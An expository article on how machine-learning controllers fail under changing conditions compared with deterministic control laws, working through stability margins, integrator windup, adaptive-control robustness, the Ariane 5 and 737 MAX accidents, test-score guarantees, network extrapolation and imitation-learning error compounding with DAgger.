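# How machine-learning controllers fail when conditions change, compared with deterministic control

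## Controllers, plants and changing conditions

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and drives a physical process, for example by opening a valve, moving an aircraft's elevator, or setting the speed of a pump in a cooling plant. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. Engineers now often fit part or all of that rule to data. Both kinds of controller can work well near the conditions their makers planned for, but conditions rarely stay there. Sensors age, valves stick, and a winter can be colder than any on record. A controller fitted to data tends to fail differently from one derived from a model of the process, which affects how operators can detect the failure and what should take over when they do.

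### Feedback

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook, starts with the usual teaching example, a household furnace. When the room is below the chosen temperature, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out, so the room warms to slightly above the chosen temperature. The thermostat then shuts the furnace off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats.

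The plant is the physical process under control, here the house. The chosen temperature is the setpoint, the thermometer in the thermostat is the sensor, and the furnace is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. (Pearson's textbook counts the actuator as part of the plant, while the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course keeps the two separate.) The system is a closed loop because the controller's action changes the plant and the measured result shapes the next action. An open-loop controller sends its commands without using measurements of the result.

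In Pearson's simplified model of a car's cruise control, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each percent of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. An open-loop controller set for 65 mph holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees, so the car slows to 60 mph on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle to ten times the difference between the desired and measured speeds. The same hill then slows the car by only 5/101 mph, about a hundredth as much.

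Feedback helps in the same way when the car itself changes. Suppose a worn engine gives only 8 mph per degree. The open-loop car drops to 52 mph on a level road, while the closed-loop car slows only from 64.4 to 64.2 mph. This is why a controller designed from a fairly rough model can still work. But a real car responds with a delay, and a correction that is too strong and too late makes the error grow. The stability margin measures how far the plant can depart from its model before that happens.

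The closed-loop car never quite reaches 65 even on the flat. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control deals with this by adding two terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command and $e$ is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the command responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The cruise control above has only the proportional term, with $K_p = 10$. With an integral term, the command keeps changing as long as any error remains, so a stable loop can settle only where the error is zero. Most feedback loops in practice still use PID controllers (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026, *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*).

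*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares at length two other methods that are common in this field. Model predictive control (MPC) uses an internal model to simulate the plant's near future at every time step, searches for the commands with the lowest predicted cost, and applies them to the real plant. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy, which is a function from observations to commands, by trying actions and adjusting the policy's parameters according to the resulting costs. MPC suits plants where measurements are scarce and a good model exists, while RL suits those where engineers can generate a great deal of experience, often in a simulator.

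### Where the learned part sits

A learned controller has at least one part that comes from data, and it matters a lot which part. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) list modelling the process, tuning the controller's parameters and replacing the controller outright. Perception can also be learned.

Learned perception turns raw sensor data into the quantities that the rest of the controller needs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, examines a network that finds other aircraft in camera images; an earlier project dealt with visual landing guidance. Even a flawless control law can do harm if such a network gives it a false measurement. In the cruise-control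 example, feedback reduced the effect of the hill a hundredfold, but it corrects almost none of a sensor error. If the speedometer reads 5 mph too high, the car settles at 59.4 mph instead of 64.4.

A learned plant model acts less directly. Engineers can fit the model inside an MPC to operating records instead of deriving it from physics. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats this step as the point where machine learning enters the control loop. If the model is wrong, the optimiser works from wrong predictions and picks the command that is best for the model rather than for the real plant. MPC measures again at each step, so feedback corrects part of the error, but it may not correct enough. In robots that push and grasp things, according to *Physical AI* (2026), an inaccurate model of contact can lead to plans that the low-level tracking controller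 cannot correct.

A learned policy's output goes directly to the actuator as a command unless engineers put another component between them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) notes that flight-control software can use a neural network this way in the inner loop, the fast loop that steadies the aircraft. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), Schoellig, Müller and colleagues tabulate the stability and safety guarantees for each family of methods, and they list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a plant model.

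A network can also add a correction to the command issued by a conventional controller. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tested this on three families of simulated plants. When they started from a heavily tuned PID and trained it together with the network, they cut the long-run cost by 1.9% to 3.5% on plants held back from training. When they started from generic PID gains, they missed their target of a 5% improvement over the best PID in all three families. A learned correction can therefore help, but much of the value in this test came from the tuned PID.

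The safest place for a learned component is usually in a supervisor that chooses setpoints and leaves ordinary controllers to reach them. Some household thermostats already work this way, using a motion detector to learn when people are at home and setting the temperature schedule to match. Chemical plants have long used the same structure without learning, in the form of cascade control, where a slow outer loop sets the target for a fast inner one, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes. A bad setpoint still does harm, because the inner controller will drive the plant to it. But the inner loop still rejects disturbances, and an engineer can put hard limits on the setpoints it accepts.

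A supervisor that changes the gains has more power than one that only picks setpoints, because poorly chosen gains can make the inner loop unstable. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a language model that failed to regulate the process when it issued commands directly. When it only adjusted the gains of a PID controller, it improved the response under normal conditions, but its adjustments became irregular once the measurement started to drift.

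### What "deterministic" means

A trained network is usually deterministic in the literal sense, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, even though engineers often contrast "deterministic" controllers with learned ones. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that if the code is deterministic and learning has stopped, the network is a function fixed by its weights, the numbers set by training.

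The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has described AI as both deterministic and non-deterministic. In a set of slides, the FAA (2024) wrote that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms", while the introduction to its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI and machine-learning algorithms. The two descriptions fit different systems, which the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes more clearly as "learned" AI, which stays as its designer left it, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. A learning system can respond differently to the same input after it adapts. A system with fixed weights can also vary its response if it chooses outputs at random, as some RL policies and most language models do.

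A machine-learning controller and a deterministic one can also have the same formula. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues show that a digital PID controller is exactly a small recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The memory holds the running integral and the last error, and three weights correspond one-to-one to the three PID gains.

Deterministic and learned controllers differ in where their behaviour comes from. A deterministic control law follows from stated assumptions, such as that the plant responds roughly linearly, the delay is below a given number of seconds, and the sensor is accurate to within a degree. Any of these may be false, but an engineer can check them against the plant. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. It depends mainly on operation resembling those examples, and nobody has written out in full what that resemblance consists of.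 Cima and colleagues call a match between the inputs in operation and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. They also write, in a line that *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes, that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". This describes how the designer arrived at the function, and it holds even when the function itself is perfectly repeatable.

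The border between learned and deterministic controllers is blurred, however. Control engineers have always used data to estimate the parameters of their models, and they set many PID gains by trial and error. A PID controller whose gains come from an optimisation algorithm is strictly a learned controller, but it keeps the properties of the PID structure, so engineers can analyse it like any other PID. The interesting cases for changing conditions are controllers that use a large neural network in place of a formula that nobody could write down.

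### Kinds of change

Schoellig and colleagues write the plant and its sensors as two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$

The state $x$ (for a house, the temperatures of its air and walls) changes from one time step to the next under the command $u$ and outside disturbances $w$. The function $f$ describes the plant's dynamics, and $h$ describes how the sensors turn the state, with some noise $v$, into the measurement $y$. A fixed controller receives only $y$ and the setpoint. Everything else in the equations can change while it runs.

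The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data used to train a learned component. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the component meets in operation. For example, if a policy that sets furnace power from indoor and outdoor temperatures is fitted to one winter of records from a house, its training distribution consists of the situations in those records and how often each occurred.

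Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to any given input stays the same. In a much colder winter, for example, the house loses heat by the same physics as before, and there is a correct furnace setting for −25 °C, but the records contain no day that cold.

Under concept drift, the relation between the input and the correct response changes. Pearson's chapter gives the example of one of its writers, who had new ovens installed against the wall behind the thermostat. When the ovens are on during a cold day, the thermostat gives a warm reading while the study stays cold. In the equations, $h$ has changed, since the same reading now calls for more heat than it used to.

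The plant's dynamics, $f$, can also change. If the furnace loses half its output, or the owner insulates the attic, the same command has a different effect. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples, including an aerial vehicle with an uncertain payload, a robot arm whose dynamics depend on what it has grasped, and a chemical plant whose feedstock varies.

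These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. For a learned policy, a change in dynamics is usually concept drift as well, because the same observation now needs a different command. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a traffic-light example in which the same number of cars waits in each lane as before, but the queues develop quite differently over the next few minutes. In a closed loop, the change then affects the inputs too, since a house that responds differently passes through temperatures missing from the old records. Changes in dynamics still need their own category because they affect both kinds of controller, including a PID, which has no training data but whose gains were chosen for the old $f$.

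Covariate shift and concept drift also become hard to tell apart outside the range of the data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails there. If the records include no day at −25 °C, they provide no old relation at that temperature to compare with a new one. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) and *CaDrift* (2026) both use "distributional shift" for concept drift alone, and count covariate shift as "virtual" concept drift.

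The speed of a change matters as well as its kind. *CaDrift* distinguishes an abrupt change, which happens in a single time step, from an incremental one, which adds a little at every step. In a gradual change, the old and new conditions alternate for a while before the new ones take over, and in a recurring one the old conditions come back, as seasons do. A furnace valve that jams is an abrupt change. A filter that clogs over months is an incremental one, which is what engineers mean by "drift", although the term "concept drift" also covers sudden changes. A sudden change usually shows clearly in the measurements but leaves very little time to act, while slow drift gives operators plenty of time but may be smaller than the sensor noise on any single day.

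### Resilience

Resilience to such changes comes down to four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Tolerating a change means continuing to work acceptably without adjustment, as the cruise control does with its worn engine. Designers of learned policies often aim for this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that one policy must work under all the variations. Schoellig and colleagues caution that this robustness somewhat reduces performance on the task, by an amount that is hard to predict.

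Detecting a change means that the system, or someone watching it, recognizes that conditions have changed, ideally before the plant is in trouble. A plain thermostat tolerates cold weather very well but cannot detect that its thermometer is inaccurate. Tolerance can even make a change harder to detect. As a valve clogs, for example, the integral term in a PID loop opens it a little further each week, and the recorded temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open.

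Degrading safely means giving up performance to keep the plant out of danger. One way to do this is with a safety filter, which checks each proposed command and changes it only if the plant could otherwise leave its safe region. A simpler backup controller can serve the same purpose.

Recovering means restoring performance under the new conditions, whether by repairing the valve, retuning the gains or retraining the network. Adaptive control, which dates from the 1960s, automates part of this process by adjusting the controller's parameters while the plant runs. Vernade and colleagues combine it with RL on a simulated running robot. The learned policy determines how the robot runs, and a lower-level adaptive controller keeps the joints on target as their dynamics change.

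## What a deterministic control law guarantees and how it fails

A plant with a single state is enough to show what an engineer can promise before switching a controller on. Let $x$ be the distance from the setpoint, changing once per time step:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + b\,u_k$$

The number $b$ is the strength of the actuator, and the engineer's model puts it at 1. Without any command, the distance grows by 20% per step, much as a broom balanced on a palm tips over faster the further it leans. Take the control law $u_k = -0.9\,x_k$. Substituting it into the plant gives

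$$x_{k+1} = (1.2 - 0.9\,b)\,x_k = 0.3\,x_k \quad \text{for } b = 1$$

A distance of 1 therefore shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027.

If the real actuator is weaker or stronger than modeled, the distance still shrinks as long as the factor $1.2 - 0.9b$ lies between −1 and 1, that is, for $b$ between about 0.22 and 2.44. The engineer knows this range before the plant runs. The loop would still settle if the actuator lost three quarters of its strength or doubled it.

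Real actuators also have limits. Suppose $|u|$ cannot exceed 1. At $x = 5$, the plant's own growth adds 1 per step and the strongest possible command subtracts 1, so the state stays at 5. Beyond 5, growth exceeds the strongest command, so no controller of any kind can bring the plant back. From 5.5, for example, the state goes to 5.6, 5.72 and 5.86 even under full command.

Within that limit, the simple law does as well as any other. Starting from 4, the command stays at its limit for eight steps while the state falls to 0.7, and after that the factor of 0.3 applies again. The recoverable set for this law is every state between −5 and 5.

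The recoverable limit depends on actuator strength. It is $5b$, so an actuator at half strength has a limit of 2.5. The closed-loop factor is then 0.75, which is comfortably stable, but the controller can no longer recover from a state of 3, as it could at full strength. The range from 0.22 to 2.44 therefore guarantees recovery only from states that the weakened actuator can still overcome.

### Gain and phase margins

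The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. In the example, the gain can increase by a factor of 2.44. Because this plant is unstable without control, the gain also can't fall below 0.22 times its original value, or the correction becomes too weak to stabilize the plant.

Each component in a control loop delays the signal a little, and if the correction comes back late enough, it adds to the error it should cancel. Engineers measure this lag in degrees of a steady wave, where 360° is a full cycle. The lecture notes *Stability margins* define the phase margin as the extra lag the loop can take before the correction adds to the error, measured at the frequency where a wave returns at its original size. In their example, the margin is about 45° at 0.8 radians per second, or a delay of roughly one second. A common rule of thumb for stable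 plants is a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 30°.

For the example plant, the phase margin is about 55°, equivalent to slightly more than one time step of delay. If every command arrives one step late, the loop oscillates but settles, with swings that shrink by about 5% per step. If every command arrives two steps late, the swings grow by about 14% per step.

A loop that has both margins may not be able to use them up at the same time. With commands one step late, the largest tolerable $b$ falls from 2.44 to 1.11. The loop therefore stays stable with an actuator that is 20% too strong or with a one-step delay, but not with both.

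### Lyapunov functions

These margins come from a linear model, which leaves out the actuator limit. To cover a whole region of states without simulating each path, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, similar to the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls at every step throughout a region, and the plant cannot leave the region without raising it, every path that starts inside ends at the target.

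$V(x) = x^2$ works for the example. When $x$ is within about 1.11 of zero, the command stays below its limit and $V$ falls to 9% of its previous value at each step. When $x$ is between 1.11 and 5, the command is at its limit and the next state is $1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$ but still positive, so $V$ falls there too. By symmetry, the same holds for negative $x$. The proof therefore covers every state within 5 of zero, including those where the command saturates.

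The same function can handle an uncertain actuator and outside disturbances. For any $b$ between 0.5 and 2.4, even one that changes from step to step, $V$ falls from every starting point within 2.5. If $b = 1$ and a disturbance pushes the plant by up to 0.2 per step, the state settles within about 0.29 of the target instead of reaching it, and the recoverable limit drops from 5 to 4.

All of these guarantees are conditional. The plant returns to its target if the growth factor is 1.2, $b$ stays in its range, the disturbance stays below its bound, and the sensor reports the true state. An engineer who drops one of these conditions loses the guarantee or has to prove a weaker one.

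### Windup, missing dynamics and false readings

Saturation does more damage when the controller has an integral term. An engineer might add one to the example so that a constant disturbance leaves no lasting error. The law becomes $u_k = -0.9\,x_k - 0.1\,s_k$, where $s_k$ is the sum of all earlier states. Without an actuator limit, this loop is stable. With the limit in place and a starting state of 4.6, the command goes straight to −1 and stays there. The state reaches zero after about 14 steps, but by then the sum has grown to 46, so the integral term alone contributes −4.6 to the command. The actuator therefore keeps pushing at full strength after the state passes zero, and after 18 steps the state is at −5.4, too far for the actuator to bring it back. The original law, which has no integral term, recovers from 4.6.

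This is integrator windup. The usual remedy, anti-windup, comes in several forms, and the simplest stops adding to the sum while the actuator is at its limit. According to the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*, it prevents the overshoot and oscillation but not the slower response, which comes from the actuator's physical limit. In the example, anti-windup makes a state of 4.6 recoverable again, but not a state of 5.1.

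Every model leaves out some dynamics, such as the time a valve takes to move or the bending of a long arm, and these omissions are a second source of failure. In the simple case of the delays above, the same law that settles in a few steps on the engineer's model goes unstable on a plant with two steps of delay that the model omitted.

A small sensor error shifts the point where the loop settles, as the speedometer did in the cruise-control example. A large error can make a control law fail even when its model is perfect. If the sensor reads 5 too high, a plant resting exactly at its target receives the full negative command and reaches −5.37 in four steps. The sensor then shows −0.37, so the plant appears to be nearly back on target.

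### Optimal and adaptive controllers

More sophisticated mathematics does not always give larger stability margins. The linear-quadratic regulator chooses commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. If it measures the complete state, it has large guaranteed margins in continuous time. The loop stays stable if its gain falls to just over half its designed value or rises by any amount, or if its phase lag grows by almost 60°. But most plants have sensors for only part of their state, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest from a model and the noisy measurements.

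In 1978 John Doyle showed that the combination has no guaranteed margin at all. His counterexample was a plant with two states, one command and one measurement. Let $m$ be the actuator's true gain divided by the gain that the filter's model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{d f}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Here $q$ is the weight the designer puts on errors and $\sigma$ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances. With both set to 1, an actuator 6% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilise the loop. With $\sigma$ at $10^{12}$, the tolerance is about two parts in ten million. Designers had often raised these two numbers hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in this plant raising them shrinks the stability margin.

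Many controllers of this type still have good margins, and Doyle suggested that designing the filter for fictitious noise could improve the poor ones. But being optimal on the model doesn't show that a controller is robust on the plant, so a designer has to test each design separately.

Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains while the plant runs, so they seem better able to cope when the plant changes. By 1980 theorists had proved several of them stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that these proofs assumed the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and exactly how its response falls off at high frequencies. The proofs also left out persistent disturbances.

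They then simulated a plant that broke these conditions. The controller treated the plant as the simple lag $2/(s+1)$, although the plant also contained a faster part, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$. With a constant setpoint of 2 and a disturbance of $0.5 \sin 8t$ on the output, the loop appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

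The drift comes from the adaptation rule, which changes each gain in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. A disturbance on the output affects both the error and the signal, so their product need not average out to zero, and the gain keeps moving for as long as the disturbance lasts. Reducing the disturbance only delays instability. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes it take about four times as long.

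Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive control algorithms of the day "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The argument went on for years. A journal later published the paper under the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), and its editor added a commentary by Karl Åström because of the research the work had prompted. Later designs did better, and one adaptive controller kept a small unmanned aircraft stable in flight with artificially added dynamics. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, still described useful stability margins for adaptive systems as an open problem, and offered a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

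### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single unprotected line of arithmetic in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the unit's sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it for commonality. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded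 that limit.

Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that physics or a large safety margin would keep the values small. That was true for Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

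The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any software error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had never happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

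The board describes a ground test that could have exposed the fault. It would have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals from the planned trajectory while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The European Space Agency's statement on the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists such a test and the removal of the processor shutdown among the corrective measures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and all 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In both crashes, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false reading.

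The aircraft had MCAS because its new engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the rule. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose if the measured angle exceeded a threshold. If the pilots reversed this with their trim switches and the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

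MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. After the crew had fully retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each movement until the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the two sensors differed by 59°. Both times, MCAS correctly applied its rule to a wrong reading, as the example law does when its sensor reads 5 too high.

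Boeing had considered an unwanted activation and classed it as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, trim it out at once, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, but Boeing tested them in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without feeding in a false sensor reading. In flight, a false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, so the accident crews had several apparent problems to deal with at once. The NTSB found that their responses did not match the assumptions. The guidance allowed about three seconds for pilots to react, but the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely, had needed 3 minutes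 and 40 seconds to understand a similar failure.

FAA (2022), which summarizes the aircraft's return to service, lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The revised software compares the two sensors and leaves MCAS off if they differ by 5.5° or more. The readings in both accidents differed by much more than that. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle rises.

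### Assumptions that someone could have checked

Each of these failures usually comes from an assumption short enough to write down. The example plant's controller assumes that $b$ lies between 0.22 and 2.44, that the state stays within $5b$, and that the sensor is right. An engineer can test the range of $b$ in a minute by giving a small command and measuring the response. The Ariane 5 software assumed that one variable would never exceed 32,767, and checking this against the planned trajectory would have shown it to be false. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying the implicit assumptions in all the flight software and checking them against the limits of the equipment.

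The 737 MAX is a harder case because Boeing did write down its assumptions about pilots. It is much harder to establish how quickly a startled crew will understand a failure than to establish the range of a variable, and testing this with only one of the symptoms gave a misleading answer. But the dependence on one sensor was visible in the design, and comparing two readings is a simple check.

An assumption that can be checked can still cause a failure if nobody checks it. According to ESA, the Ariane 5 programme made thousands of corrections during tests and reviews but still missed the overflow.

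## Why a learned controller can fail outside its training data

For the example plant, the engineer could prove that every state within 5 of the target returns to it if a short list of conditions holds. The usual evidence for a learned controller is its average performance on examples not used in training. That evidence can be strong without covering any state outside the range of those examples.

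### What a test score guarantees

Suppose engineers test a finished controller in $N$ new situations and give each run a cost between 0 for success and 1 for failure. If the situations are independent random draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \text{average test cost} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.05. If a controller fails in 5% of the runs, its true failure rate is therefore at most about 10%, with 99% confidence. Engineers don't need to know the distribution or how the controller works internally, which makes this kind of guarantee attractive for neural networks.

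The formula applies to a controller that engineers finalized before the test. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), Majumdar, Farid and Sonar proved a related bound that uses the training examples but adds a penalty for complex policies. From 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, they obtained a policy for a small drone with a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6% on new courses. In a netted test area, the real drone got through 18 of 20 courses.

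This guarantee depends on the new courses coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Majumdar and colleagues also extend it to allow some difference between the two distributions, but the basic 88.6% figure does not apply to a forest or to a drone with a bent propeller.

A controller that performs well on average can also fail disastrously in rare situations. Suppose it gives a ruinous command in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random situations will miss the failure about nine times in ten, but at ten decisions a second, the controller would face such a situation about every 17 minutes.

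Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces many of the difficulties of combining learning with control to a difference in goals. Control engineers often want a controller that works well for every possible input. Machine-learning researchers consider this impossible when the input has many dimensions, so they aim to do well on average over the inputs that actually occur.

### Three copies of one control law

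Suppose an engineer trains three networks to copy the law $u = -0.9x$ from records in which $x$ always stays between −1 and 1. All three match the law perfectly in that range, so they get identical test scores. Outside it, they do different things:

| Copy | Size of the command when $x$ is beyond 1 | Command at $x = 2$ | Recovers from states up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | continues the line, up to the actuator limit of 1 | −1 | 5 |
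| Flat | stays at its edge value, 0.9 | −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Fading | $0.9\,e^{-(\lvert x\rvert-1)}$ | −0.33 | 1.9 |

The last column follows from the plant's own growth, which adds $0.2x$ per step. The state shrinks only while the command is larger than that. The two are equal at $x = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ for the flat copy and at about $x = 1.88$ for the fading copy.

If a disturbance knocks the plant to 2, the straight copy brings it back through 1.4 and 0.68 to 0.20, and the flat copy does nearly as well. The fading copy pushes in the right direction but too weakly, so the state rises to 2.07, 2.17 and 2.33. On the ninth step it passes 5, and from there no controller could bring it back. More records between −1 and 1 would not have helped the engineer tell the three copies apart.

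A network's behaviour far from its training data depends largely on its activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each unit. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, instead approach a constant.

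That constant can differ from the value at the edge of the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with sigmoid units, another S-shaped type, to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the correct value at both edges is 9.

The fading copy matches a pattern in larger networks, although it looks the most artificial. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and this constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. If the records in the example are symmetric around the target, the constant guess with the smallest squared error is a command of zero.

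The straight copy succeeds partly because the law it copies happens to be a straight line. Rocha and colleagues argue that a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true relation exactly and the training data cover enough of that relation to identify it. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of them will not reproduce the other 47. Many physical relations are curved. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so a ReLU network that learned it at low speeds would underestimate it at high speeds.

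### How errors compound

In a closed loop, unlike in most prediction tasks, an error affects the next input, because the controller's command changes the state it sees next. When the fading copy starts from a state of 2, its command differs from the engineer's law by 0.67. The difference grows to 0.76 at a state of 2.33 and 0.91 at 3.3. Each error moves the plant further from the training range, which makes the copy's next error larger.

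An outside disturbance started that failure, but a policy can also fail through its own mistakes alone. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such mistakes can worsen the performance of a policy that learns by imitating an expert, such as a human driver or an existing controller.

Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the copy errs at step $t$ in the states the expert visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances over the task. Until its first error the copy follows the expert exactly, so the chance that the first error falls on step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the copy may be in states it has never seen, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore

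$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ over $T = 100$ steps, the upper bound is 100 errors, or one at every step. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be $T\varepsilon = 1$.

A policy can be this bad. Suppose it always errs on the first step but would make no other mistakes on the expert's path. It agrees with the expert 99% of the time in tests on that path, but in operation it leaves the path at once and may never return. If errors are instead spread evenly over the task, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake has an expected cost of about 37.

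Bagnell describes a driving game in which a simple linear model learned to predict a human player's steering from the screen image. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, so it had not just memorised the examples. But when it drove, it left the road three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data from the player fixed this. The player had rarely been near the edge of the road, so the data contained few examples of how to get back.

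Whether errors compound depends on how quickly the loop recovers from them. Under the engineer's law, any displacement in the example plant shrinks to 0.3 times its previous size at each step. The displacements caused by a single stray command therefore add up to only about 1.4 times the size of that command.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

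1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to imitate the recorded commands.
2. The policy performs the task itself. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the command that would have been right. The system records this command but does not carry it out.
3. The new records join the old ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

If a policy steers too close to the edge of the road, DAgger trains the next policy on examples of how the expert would steer away from it. In the driving game, this reduced failures to nearly zero with the same number of labelled examples.

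DAgger also improves the guarantee. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the lowest error that a policy of the chosen type can reach on the collected states. If $u$ is 3, the earlier figures give an extra cost of about 3 plus a constant, instead of 100. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when even the expert can't recover from a mistake, and then DAgger gives no improvement. The guarantee is also weak if no policy of the chosen type can fit all the collected data.

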